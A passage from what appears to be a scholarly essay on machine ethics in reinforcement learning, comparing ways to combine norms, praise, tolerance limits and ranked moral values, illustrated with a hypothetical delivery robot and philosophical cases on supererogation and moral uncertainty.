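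Something like this happened in Neufeld's second Pac-Man test, which used a larger maze with two ghosts and forbade eating either. The agent that learned from a weighted sum won 91.9% of its games and ate about one ghost in every 30. The agent that put norms strictly first stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate any norm. By the norms-only definition, this was the right choice and the weighted-sum agent was unethical. The two methods had agreed in the smaller game.

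*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) makes the same criticism of the earlier work on ranked norms. If a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions, and the chance of a collision in the garage is zero, the car will never leave the garage.

This is a general problem for theories in which some reasons have infinitely more weight than others. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when a weightier reason only probably applies. For the robot, if norms take priority only when a breach is certain, they will hardly ever take priority. If they take priority at any level of risk, the robot can't phone. If they take priority only above a risk of 1%, the robot may run either of two errands that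 each carry a risk of 0.6%, but not both.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. One way to defend these theories is to ignore risks below a certain size, which adds a tolerance to them.

### The most praise within a limit

A designer can state a tolerance directly as a limit, L, on expected violations. A policy is then ethical if its normative score is at least −L and no other policy within the limit has a higher evaluative score. In the original case, where phoning carries no risk, this definition gives the following verdicts.

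| Limit on expected violations | Ethical policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.5 | CALL |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | GATE |
| 1 to just under 2 | GARDEN |
| 2 or more | BLANKET |

A limit of 0.01 also solves the problem of the risky phone call, since CALL's score of −0.01 is barely acceptable. And the limit can select GATE, which no weighted sum could do.

GATE succeeds only if the robot can't choose at random. If it could, a limit of 0.5 would select a coin toss between CALL and GARDEN, which dominates GATE. A coin toss isn't a policy in Neufeld's 2022 paper, where a policy assigns one act to each state, but it is in the 2026 paper, where a policy assigns probabilities to the available acts.

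A limit is meant to allow for accidents, but an agent that maximises praise will use any remaining allowance for deliberate breaches. If phoning carries no risk and the limit is 0.01, the best policy is to phone 99 times in 100 and otherwise enter the garden, which raises the evaluative score to 1.02. A designer could apply the limit to each run separately, so that the robot may never break a norm. That would rule out the coin toss and GATE, but also the risky phone call.

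Even without random choice, a tolerance can permit deliberate violations. Alcaraz proposes a margin, δ, within which an act's expected violations count as equal to the lowest available. In one example, three acts have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority selects the first act, and a margin of 0.3 allows the second. Alcaraz then tested a margin of 1 on a simulated taxi, which took a short cut over pavement where driving was forbidden. The taxi deliberately committed one violation to gain a greater reward.

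The margin may not limit total violations either, because Alcaraz's agent applies it afresh in every state. Suppose the delivery robot has a margin of 1 and estimates future violations by assuming it will avoid them where it can. On the pavement, entering the garden is within the margin. Once the robot is inside, taking the blanket is too, so it breaks two norms despite its margin of 1.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler weaken the order of norms instead of setting a limit. They score each policy by multiplying its compliance with each norm by bʳ, where r is the norm's rank (higher means more important), and adding the results. The sum also includes the agent's task, with no multiplier. A very large b reproduces the strict order, while a b near 1 gives everything almost equal weight. They set b to 10, train agents with many different penalties, and keep the penalties that produce the best-scoring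 policies.

They tried this on a Pac-Man game with two conflicting norms. The more important one required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the other forbade eating ghosts at all. The better of their two learning methods broke the first norm in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost the first norm requires. Without norms, the same method broke the first norm in 73% of games and ate 3.64 ghosts per game. In a version that permitted eating blue ghosts, moving b towards a strict order only slightly improved compliance with the more important norm and made compliance with the other much worse.

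A similar rule would suit the delivery robot quite well. If one broken norm cancels ten points of praise, the risky phone call scores 0.9, passing by scores 0 and entering the garden scores −7, so the robot phones. But this rule is again a weighted sum, so the robot would still trespass if there were enough injured people in the garden.

### Where the limit comes from

Each of these repairs needs a numerical threshold. Alcaraz leaves δ to experts, and reports a reply by Makarova and Abbas to the complaint that such thresholds are arbitrary. They say that in engineering, the thresholds would come from empirical studies and risk assessments. This is a reasonable answer for collisions, where a regulator can compare a car's accident rate with that of human drivers. It is less convincing for the garden, because a study can establish how often a robot will trespass under each policy, but somebody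 still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

A limit is at least easy to understand. Neighbours can more easily discuss whether they would accept one trespass in a hundred emergencies than whether a point of praise is worth a tenth of a broken norm. A designer can also set a separate limit for each norm, such as zero for knocking people down and something higher for trespass.

Alcaraz also suggests calculating the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst options, which makes it depend on options the agent won't take. If the margin is half the gap, the delivery robot may break one norm because its worst option breaks two, so it enters the garden. If there is no blanket on the porch, the worst option breaks only one norm, the margin shrinks to 0.5, and the robot has to stay on the path.

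A fixed limit avoids this, but the designer must also choose the period it covers. A limit of 0.01 expected violations, applied at the moment of the emergency, keeps the robot out of the garden. If the same limit covers a whole day and such emergencies occur on one day in a thousand, a robot that always responds by entering the garden and taking the blanket has 0.002 expected violations. This is well within the limit, and the robot earns the most praise.

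## Good acts that no one is required to do

A limit on violations restricts how far a robot may go to earn praise, but it does not determine whether the robot must earn any. Most of the definitions so far require it to. Suppose the delivery robot passes a neighbour struggling with her shopping. Carrying the bags has an evaluation of 0.5, and no norm requires it. A robot that rolls on scores 0 for norms and 0 for evaluation, while one that helps scores 0 and 0.5. Under the strict definition, the robot that rolls on is therefore unethical. Adding the two scores or using praise as a tie-breaker gives the same result.

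This result is odd because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added the evaluative side to make room for supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. A definition that requires the highest evaluative score makes these acts obligatory again and brings back the older view that every good act is a duty.

On a busy street, the robot would also carry bags all day and make only the deliveries that a norm required, because its own task counts only in the choice among ethical policies.

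### The soldier and the grenade

Urmson's 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes*, summarised in a 1982 critical reply of the same title, describes soldiers practising with live grenades when one grenade slips and rolls towards the squad. A soldier throws himself on it and dies, saving the others. Nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same, so the act was not a duty. It was clearly not wrong either. But calling it "permitted" leaves out that it deserves praise, so it does not fit the usual three categories of required, permitted and wrong.

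Under the strict definition, the soldiers who took cover acted unethically, because each could have had a higher evaluative score without breaking a norm.

Chisholm's 1963 scheme generalises the example by classifying acts according to whether doing them is good or bad and whether not doing them is good or bad. David Heyd describes the scheme in *Supererogation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised 2024). The examples here involve the delivery robot.

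| Kind of act | Doing it | Not doing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Good | Bad | Handing a parcel to its addressee |
| Neutral | Neither | Neither | Choosing the left pavement |
| Forbidden | Bad | Good | Opening the parcel |
| Supererogatory | Good | Not bad | Carrying a neighbour's shopping |
| Offence | Bad | Not good | Slamming a garden gate |

Heyd objects that this scheme wrongly describes omitting a supererogatory act as "not bad", when the omission can have bad results, as it would have for Urmson's squad. He suggests combining evaluative and normative terms instead, so that the act is good to do but not wrong to omit. Two separate scores can express this, since doing the act raises the evaluative score and omitting it does not lower the normative score.

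His view of duties as a minimum also explains why the two scores should serve different purposes. Duties are relatively fixed and have clear criteria for being met, whereas ideals are open-ended because a person can always be kinder or do more for others.

A requirement to reach the highest available score keeps changing if that score has no fixed limit. In the case where a wall blocks the garden, CALL has the best normative and evaluative scores and is ethical. Suppose a software update lets the robot also say a few comforting words over the wall, with an evaluation of 0.1. The highest evaluative score rises to 1.1, and a robot that only phones, as it did before the update, becomes unethical.

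### Why the best act is not always required

Supererogation is still puzzling. If throwing oneself on the grenade is the best thing to do, there seems to be more reason to do it than anything else, and it is hard to see how morality could permit someone to do what they have less reason to do. This puzzle assumes that an act is a duty whenever the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons for any alternative, which Muñoz calls the More Reason Principle in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*.

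Some philosophers accept the principle and reject supererogation. Luther and Calvin held that everything good is a duty, and concluded that no human being can do everything duty requires. The delivery robot is in a similar position, because all five of its policies fail the strict definition. Fritts and Miller (2020) defend a modern perfectionism in *Must we be perfect?*. One of their arguments is that none of the main ethical theories generates the category of supererogatory acts or has much room for it.

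If perfectionists are right, the strict definition is less unreasonable than it looks. But it would be odd for the Barcelona group to defend the definition by appealing to perfectionism, because if every good act is required, the group loses its main reason for having an evaluative score.

The simplest reply is that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" gives advice, while "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may state a duty. According to Heyd, the claim that whatever is good ought to be done is plausible only if "ought" is used in the advisory sense. This distinction shows a gap in the argument for perfectionism, but it doesn't explain why some good acts are duties and others aren't.

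One explanation is that morality requires only what is good enough, so an act is permissible if it is better than some baseline, even if something better is available. Another is that supererogatory acts involve loss or risk for the agent. John Rawls held that they would normally be duties without that loss or risk. Joseph Raz described a second-order permission to set aside reasons for making a sacrifice, even when those reasons are conclusive. Heyd objects that exemptions of this kind don't explain why small favours and forgiveness are optional, since they often involve little sacrifice. He thinks part of the value of supererogatory acts comes from the agent's freedom not to do them.

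Muñoz argues that any solution needs two independent factors, reasons and prerogatives. Reasons count in favour of an act and can make it a duty, while prerogatives only make an act permissible. A person's prerogative not to give up his arms makes it permissible to keep them, but doesn't make keeping them better. An act is obligatory only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative.

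A robot seems to have no such prerogatives, since it has no life or health of its own to protect. But its individual score measures something that matters to people, because when the robot stops to help, a customer waits longer and the owner may lose money. If the owner is allowed to walk past without helping with a neighbour's shopping, it would be surprising if her robot were not. A robot's prerogative is best understood as belonging to the people it works for, and a designer can reasonably make it smaller when the only loss is a late parcel.

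### A minimum and a grade

Heyd's division between duties and ideals suggests a different classification. A policy is permissible if

V_N = the highest V_N that any policy has,

and impermissible otherwise. The evaluative score, V_E, is then a grade. It records how much good the policy does, but a low grade never makes a policy impermissible.

| Policy | V_N | Grade (V_E) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
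| PASS | 0 | 0 | Permissible |
| CALL | 0 | 1 | Permissible and praiseworthy |
| GATE | −0.5 | 1.6 | Impermissible |
| GARDEN | −1 | 3 | Impermissible, though it does more good |
| BLANKET | −2 | 3.5 | Impermissible, though it does the most good |

The classification permits the same policies as Neufeld's norms-only definition, so it needs no existence condition either. It also classifies CALL as better than PASS. Like other approaches that give norms strict priority, it has difficulty with small risks, so a designer would need to add a tolerance.

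The designer still has to decide which permissible policy the robot should learn. One option is to choose the policy with the highest V_0 + k·V_E, where a higher k makes the robot more generous with its owner's time. PASS then has a total of 10 and CALL has 8 + k, so the robot phones if k is above 2. When the designer added praise and penalties together, a high enough weight sent the robot into the garden. No value of k can do that here, because GARDEN is not a permissible policy.

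The philosopher Frances Kamm describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and could instead save a life at great personal sacrifice. He may break the promise to save the life. If his only options are saving the life and doing nothing, he may do nothing. But he may not choose doing nothing over keeping the promise. No ranking on a single scale fits all three judgements, because if doing nothing is good enough to choose over the rescue, and the rescue is good enough to choose over lunch, then doing nothing should be good enough to choose over lunch.

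The minimum-plus-grade classification can give all three verdicts if the norm about promises has an exception for saving lives. Breaking the promise to save the life then doesn't lower the normative score. Doing nothing lowers it by one point, but only if the person could keep the promise, because the 2022 penalties apply an obligation only where the agent can fulfil it.

A similar exception to the norm against trespass would make PASS, CALL, GATE and GARDEN all permissible, with grades of 0, 1, 1.6 and 3 respectively. Going in to give first aid would then be better, but not required. With the same exception, using praise as a tie-breaker would oblige the robot to go in.

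### A duty of easy rescue

The most obvious complaint about the classification is that it permits PASS, in which the robot rolls past someone who has collapsed when it could get help by making a phone call. Muñoz reports a standard objection to theories on which the reasons for helping others can make helping commendable but never required. The objection is that these theories allow us to let people die even when saving them would require almost no sacrifice. When the evaluative score serves only as a grade, it too can commend helping but never require it.

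A defender of the classification can reply that phoning was never supererogatory. Common morality includes a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help someone in serious need when they can do so with little sacrifice. The designer should add that missing duty to the norms.

Adding it changes the evaluative scores as well as the normative ones. The consistency rule allows an obligatory act to have a positive evaluation, so phoning could still earn its point of praise. But on Heyd's account, doing one's duty earns no credit. If the designer agrees and lowers the evaluation of phoning to 0, every policy that includes the call loses a point:

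| Policy | V_N | Grade (V_E) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | −1 | 0 | Impermissible |
| CALL | 0 | 0 | Permissible |
| GATE | −0.5 | 0.6 | Impermissible |
| GARDEN | −1 | 2 | Impermissible |
| BLANKET | −2 | 2.5 | Impermissible |

CALL is now the only permissible policy, and it earns no praise, which seems right for a phone call. PASS and GARDEN have the same normative score because each breaks exactly one norm under the 2022 rules. It seems less right to treat abandoning someone and stepping onto a lawn to save him as equally serious failures. The two policies still have different grades, but the designer would do better to give the duty of rescue a larger penalty or make it an exception to the norm against trespass.

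The designer also has to decide what counts as easy. Phoning lowers the robot's individual score by 2 points and going into the garden lowers it by 5, so a ceiling of 3 would require the robot to phone but not to go into the garden. The normative reward for an act depends only on the state and the act, so the robot's description of the state must include whatever determines the size of the reduction, such as how long the customer has been waiting.

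### Saving one person when you could save two

A duty of easy rescue doesn't cover cases where every way of helping requires a large sacrifice. The philosopher Joe Horton described one in 2017. A building is collapsing with two people inside. You can do nothing, save one person and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large, but saving only one seems wrong because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more.

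In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1979) had made a similar point in reply to the philosopher Charles Fried. If saving either Fried's life or his umbrella would take a heroic sacrifice, nobody could criticise Parfit for saving neither, but people could criticise him for saving the umbrella instead of Fried.

The delivery robot can face the same choice without breaking a norm. Suppose two people lie injured at the far end of a public lane. An ambulance is on its way, but both need first aid, and the robot would lose 6 points on its own task by going down the lane. Once there, it can treat both in the time it takes to treat one.

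| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| NONE | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ONE | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| BOTH | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three policies have the best normative score, so all are permissible. ONE even gets a respectable grade, although the robot leaves a person untreated for no reason. Muñoz makes this objection to every theory with a single baseline. If doing nothing is above the baseline, then saving one person, which is better, must be above it too.

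In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) propose a principle called Costless Good, which says it is wrong to make a sacrifice for some good when the same sacrifice would bring about a greater good. They use it to argue that people who give to charity ought to choose the charity that will do the most good with the gift, even if they had no duty to give. Horton and Pummer admit that the principle is controversial.

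A designer could add a second test, under which a policy is impermissible if another policy has a higher evaluative score and individual and normative scores that are at least as high. ONE fails this test because of BOTH. NONE passes, because any policy that does more good takes more of the robot's time. The verdicts on PASS and CALL also stay the same, since phoning lowers the individual score by 2 points. If phoning didn't lower that score, PASS would fail the test even without a duty of rescue.

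Whether ONE is permissible therefore depends on what else the robot could have done. If only one person lay in the lane, treating that person would be permissible and praiseworthy. Under the strict definition the verdict also depended on the alternatives, but every better act counted, however demanding, whereas here a better act counts only if it is no more demanding than the act being judged.

An exact comparison of costs is fragile. If treating the second person delayed the robot by a few seconds, BOTH would have an individual score of 3.9 and ONE would become permissible again. Muñoz's account avoids this problem by weighing the difference. These are his illustrative weights for Horton's case:

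| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reasons for saving both have a weight of 10. Doing nothing is permissible because the total for it is 11, and saving one is wrong because the total for it is only 5. Prerogatives also depend on which options are compared. If a person would lose his arms whether he saved one or two people, that loss gives him no prerogative to save only one.

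A designer could imitate this by letting the robot give up to one point of praise for each point it saves on its own task. Choosing ONE over BOTH gives up 2 points of praise and saves only 0.1, so it is impermissible. Choosing NONE over BOTH gives up 4 and saves 6.1, so it is permissible.

But this exchange rate can't replace the duty of easy rescue. In the original case, the robot earns half a point of praise for each task point it gives up by phoning, and about two-thirds of a point for each one it gives up by treating both people in the lane. Any rate that required it to phone would therefore also require it to go down the lane. Whether a rescue is easy depends on the size of the sacrifice, which a ratio doesn't measure.

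Horton pointed out a further difficulty. It seems natural that people should do something permissible rather than something wrong. But if saving nobody is permissible and saving only one person is wrong, this principle implies that someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. Horton avoids this conclusion by denying that doing nothing is permissible for someone who is willing to make the sacrifice. Muñoz rejects the principle. In his table, there is more reason to save one person than to do nothing, even though saving one is wrong and doing nothing is permissible.

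Theron Pummer's *All or nothing, but if not all, next best or nothing* keeps both of Horton's judgements and adds conditional permissions. Saving only one child is wrong, but it can be permissible given that you are not going to save both.

The problem matters for training. Suppose a designer turns Horton's judgement into a norm, so that ONE has a normative score of −1, and puts norms strictly first. A robot that hasn't yet learned how to treat two people then prefers NONE to ONE and leaves both without aid. Pummer's solution would remove the penalty as long as the robot is not going to do BOTH.

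### Bad acts that no norm forbids

Acts that are bad to do but not forbidden, the last row of Chisholm's scheme, have no effect on the scores. Suppose the robot has finished charging but stays at the only charging point because it is a convenient place to wait for orders, while other robots queue. The designer gives this an evaluation of −0.4 and writes no norm against it. The evaluative reward is max(0, −0.4) = 0, so the robot gets the same ethical reward as it would for choosing the left pavement. If blocking the charger also helps the robot's own task, the ethical-optimal policy is to block it, because the individual score breaks ties between policies with equal ethical scores.

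The strict definition treats two optional matters very differently. The robot that blocks the charger can still count as ethical, but the robot that leaves a neighbour to carry her own shopping cannot, even though blocking the charger is bad and not helping the neighbour is only a failure to do something good.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cut off negative evaluations to avoid restricting the agent further, and their definition needs this cut-off. If blocking the charger lowered the evaluative score, no policy that included it could have the highest score available, so the definition would in effect forbid an act that no norm forbids. But the same reasoning applies to praise, because rewarding the robot for carrying shopping and requiring the highest reward in effect forbids it to walk past without helping.

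Philosophers disagree about whether any acts are bad but not forbidden. Chisholm thought there must be some. Mellema (2020), in *Offence and Virtue Ethics*, quotes his argument that a system with a place for what is good but not obligatory should also have one for what is bad but not forbidden. Heyd is doubtful because the examples that come to mind are trivial, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, and he thinks morality prohibits seriously bad acts. Goodness is open-ended, so morality can't require all of it, but nothing similar stops morality from forbidding what is very bad. Atkins and Nance (2015) reply to Liberto, another sceptic, that her reasons for denying that there are bad but permitted acts would also count against supererogatory ones.

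Heyd may be right that these acts are minor, but that is a weaker reason to ignore them in a delivery robot. The robot is unlikely to face a choice about shielding others from a grenade, but it may block a charger or a doorway many times a day.

If a policy must meet a minimum and also receives a grade, the designer can drop the cut-off, because a low grade doesn't make a policy impermissible. An act that no norm prohibits would receive its full evaluation, positive or negative, and a prohibited act would receive 0, since its penalty already counts against it. Blocking the charger would then be permissible with a grade of −0.4. Without the cut-off, the designer would have to evaluate bad acts as well as good ones.

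With a single grade, praise would also cancel blame. A robot that carries the shopping and blocks the charger would get 0.1 and rank above one that does neither. A designer who objects to that would need to keep blame as a separate score.

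## Ranking several moral values

Both of the delivery robot's norms protect property, and all its praise is for helping someone. Its normative and evaluative scores could therefore equally represent two moral values, respect for property and beneficence, and a designer could decide which matters more.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the Barcelona group's approach from one moral value to a ranked set of them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published the full version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

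The 2023 paper defines a value system as a set of one or more moral values with a total order, which ranks one of any two values above the other. A policy is ethical if and only if it is best in lexicographic order, starting with the highest-ranked value.

The list also includes the agent's own task, under the name "achievement". The name comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, where it means personal success and competence. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't allow achievement to come first, because they hold that the end doesn't justify the means. They intend it to rank below "higher ethical standards", but their formal condition requires only one value above it, so a designer could rank the agent's task second out of ten. The group's earlier definitions used the task only to choose between policies that were already ethical.

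### One reward for each value

Each value has a single reward, which is positive for a praiseworthy act, negative for a blameworthy one and zero for a neutral one. For ecology, protecting a forest brings a positive reward and cutting it down a negative one. The single reward merges the normative and evaluative parts of a value, and the definition no longer mentions norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the merger by pointing out that one act can't both promote and demote the same value.

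A course of action can do both, however. Suppose again that the garden is open to the public and a bystander blocks the gateway. Knocking the bystander down loses 1 point of beneficence, while the phone call and first aid gain 3, for a total of 2. Phoning from the pavement gains only 1. The robot knocks the bystander down whether property or beneficence ranks first, because property isn't at stake and the harm and the help count towards the same value. To prevent this, a designer could make avoiding harm a separate value and rank it above beneficence. Medical ethics already separates the two in its four main principles of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

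The merged reward also doesn't distinguish duties from good deeds. An ethical policy must earn the highest total reward available, so good deeds become compulsory again unless they conflict with a higher-ranked value. But the merged reward now penalises bad acts that no norm forbids, such as blocking the charger, which brings a reward of −0.4 instead of 0.

Merging the two parts gives each value a single score, so the existence condition is no longer needed. As with ranked norms, a finite model has an ethical policy for every ranking.

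### From a ranking to weights

In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent chooses among four acts that affect three values. The totals in the last column are added here for comparison.

| Act | Highest-ranked value | Middle value | Lowest-ranked value | Total with weights 100, 10 and 1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 7 |
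| C | 8 | 4 | 3 | **843** | **15** |
| D | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 10 |

B and C tie on the highest-ranked value and C is better on the next, so C is the ethical choice. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 put all four acts in the same order as the ranking. But the weights only need to put the ethical act first, and smaller ones can do that. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weights that work because they assume that rewarding the agent has a cost for the designer. They suggest 4, 3 and 1 for this example, although equal weights would also work.

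The researchers prove that suitable positive weights exist for any ranking in any finite model. With two values, the proof works like the earlier one for the ethical weight. With three, they combine the two lowest-ranked values into one reward and treat it as the lower of two values. Repeating this step extends the proof to any number of values.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for a ranked task without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a less important objective first. This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, because the theorem's weights are for one particular model.

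Learning directly from a ranking is difficult because most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's score from the present reward and the score of the next state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that this equation doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks, and that some earlier methods failed even to reach the goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* offers algorithms with proofs of convergence, but a designer who converts the ranking into weights can use any ordinary learning algorithm.

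The conversion follows the group's earlier three-step algorithm with two changes. The second step picks the best policy according to the ranking, and the third fixes the weight for achievement at 1 and solves for the other weights together.

### A car that values safety, comfort and achievement

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a small grid where a car has to reach its destination. Some cells are bumpy, and two pedestrians walk around the grid partly at random. At each step the car moves zero, one or two cells up, left or right.

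| Rank | Value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | −10 for hitting a pedestrian |
| 2 | Comfort | −10 for driving over bumpy ground |
| 3 | Achievement | +14 for arriving; −1 for every other step |

The first step of the algorithm found 14 policies. The ethical policy scores 0 on safety, 0 on comfort and 6 on achievement. A policy that optimizes only achievement scores 10 on it but loses 27.5 points on safety and comfort combined. Behaving ethically therefore delays the car by about four steps. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a car trained on the weighted sum learned the ethical policy.

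As with the travelling merchant's norms, nobody could infer the ranking from these weights, since safety ranks first but has the lowest one.

The weights are also not necessarily the smallest that work. The third step minimises the ethical policy's weighted total, which here is 6 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.55 × 0 = 6. Since the policy scores 0 on safety and comfort, the total is 6 for any weights, so minimising it does not favour small ones. If even the safest policy carried some risk of hitting a pedestrian, its safety score would be negative, and raising the safety weight would lower the total without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid both problems.

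In this test, one policy is best on both safety and comfort, so swapping them in the ranking would select the same policy. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when two moral values conflict. Moving achievement above comfort could change which policy is selected, since the car might then save time by driving over bumps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report in the 2026 article that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the ordering of the values.

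The test also works better because safety and comfort have only penalties. Any policy that avoids those penalties gets the best possible score, so several policies can tie, and a lower-ranked value can then be used to choose between them. If the designer also rewarded the car each time it stopped for a pedestrian, the car could get the highest safety score by staying at the crossing and never reaching its destination.

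### The cost of more values

To measure the computing cost, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. Moving along a dimension brings a penalty for the corresponding value. They tested two to nine values on grids two to nine cells wide, with ten runs of each combination. These are the average times for grids seven cells wide:

| Number of values | Number of states | Time |
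|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each additional value makes the grid seven times larger, but the time grows by factors of about 8, 14 and 25. Of the 64 combinations, half took at most 10 seconds and 13 took more than 10 hours. The first step, finding the policies that are best for some weights, takes almost all the time. The other two steps together take about a hundredth of a second even with seven values.

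The method can therefore handle the four principles of medical ethics in a fairly small model, but it could handle Schwartz's ten values only in the smallest models.

### The delivery robot under each ranking

The robot loses 1 point of respect for property for each trespass or theft, and gains points of beneficence equal to the evaluation of each helpful act. The scores are then the same as before, with the individual score representing achievement.

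| Ranking, from most to least important | Ethical policy |
|---|---|
| Property, beneficence, achievement | CALL |
| Property, achievement, beneficence | PASS |
| Beneficence, property, achievement | BLANKET |
| Beneficence, achievement, property | BLANKET |

If property ranks first and beneficence second, the robot phones from the pavement, provided phoning carries no risk of trespass. If beneficence ranks first, the robot enters the garden and takes the blanket, because half a point of beneficence outweighs any loss of property. It would also break a window to fetch a second blanket if that helped even slightly.

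The formal condition requires only one value above achievement. The robot in the second row meets it by respecting property, so it counts as ethical even though it puts its delivery ahead of the injured person.

No ranking of these three values selects GARDEN, although many people would probably choose it. A ranking can't express the view that first aid justifies a trespass but a blanket doesn't justify a theft, because both choices set beneficence against property. A designer could instead set a minimum for each value, an option that *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* mentions. With minimums of −1 for property and 3 for beneficence, only GARDEN qualifies.

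Dividing beneficence into two values, such as saving life and comforting, also works. Phoning, clearing the airway and watching the person's breathing would then count as saving life, while talking to the person and fetching a blanket would count as comforting.

| Policy | Saving life | Property | Comforting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CALL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GATE | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| GARDEN | 3 | −1 | 0 |
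| BLANKET | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |

If the values are ranked in the order of the columns, GARDEN is ethical because it ties with BLANKET on saving life and does better on property. The robot's options and the worth of each act have not changed, so the designer's list of values matters as much as their order, and the theorem cannot be used to choose either.

### Who sets the ranking

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that a society already shares a value system. This is a large assumption, since neighbours who agree that property and beneficence both matter may disagree about which comes first. The 2023 definition requires someone to rank every pair of values, but Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had earlier developed a method for choosing norms that needs only partial preferences, so a society could leave some pairs unranked.

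One defence of complete rankings is that a machine needs an answer when values conflict. A Chinese article on self-driving cars, *自动驾驶价值敏感设计与伦理原则排序的实现机制*, argues that software with unranked values can deadlock in extreme traffic situations, and recommends a lexicographic order of ethical principles. Any other rule that always gives an answer would also break the deadlock, so the case for a particular ranking has to come from the values themselves.

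The user can decide how much some values matter. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a passenger with back pain and a tight budget who gives saving money a weight of 0.5, comfort 0.4 and speed 0.1. With those weights, the car brakes for a speed bump instead of accelerating over it. This seems fair because the passenger pays the fare and feels the bump. Letting the passenger decide how much a pedestrian's safety matters would be much less fair.

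Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a fixed ranking. They consider an organisation, such as a fire department, that wants a protocol for its members, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to define a function that perfectly captures its preferences among values. Their method computes the undominated protocols, and the organisation's decision-makers choose among them. For the robot, with property and beneficence as the values, the method rules out only PASS, because CALL is as good on property and better on beneficence. The decision-makers could choose GATE or GARDEN, which no ranking of those two values selects, but they would have to make the difficult choice themselves.

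People who agree on a ranking for one situation may reject it in another. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a dog running in front of a self-driving car. The car can swerve towards oncoming traffic, hit the roadside barrier or injure the dog, and the first two options risk only material damage. If property ranks above beneficence, the car hits the dog. Someone might accept that ranking for the delivery robot, which can still phone for help, but find it appalling for the car. The article proposes building stakeholders' value hierarchies into the car's design, along with context-dependent rules for handing over control.

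*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that systems should keep revising ethical preferences while they run, through negotiation among the people who use them or are affected by them. Negotiation may suit a dispute about where robots can park, but in the garden case one of the people affected has collapsed and can't take part.

Finding the weights for a new ranking takes little computation. The policies from the first step of the 2023 algorithm include an ethical one for every possible ranking, so a designer has to repeat only the last two steps. But the new weights change the reward, so an agent that learns from it has to train again before its behaviour matches the new ranking.

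## Deciding by reasons or by several moral theories

People who disagree about how to rank moral values may also disagree about what makes an act right. A utilitarian judges an act by how much good it does, while a believer in absolute duties holds that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Someone who has to act without knowing which theory is correct faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty. Researchers have tried to handle this uncertainty by having a machine consult several theories, or reason from particular facts instead of a theory.

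### Stealing insulin

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) present a method that uses several moral theories. They test it on a case that the philosopher Jules Coleman discussed in 1992. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more. His neighbour Carla has insulin at home, but Hal does not have permission to enter her house and take it.

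In a short version of the case, Hal's next delivery arrives in two hours. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour without insulin, so he has only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of surviving if he waits. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that he and Carla both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

One theory is utilitarian and counts each death as −10. Waiting then has an expected total of −8.4 and stealing has −5, so Hal should steal. The other theory forbids stealing absolutely, so any chance of theft is wrong and Hal should wait.

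To combine such verdicts, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection, in which you imagine looking back on a decision from each way it could turn out. An outcome is regrettable under a theory if

- another policy could have led to an outcome that is better under that theory, and
- that other policy already had the better prospects under the theory when the agent made the decision.

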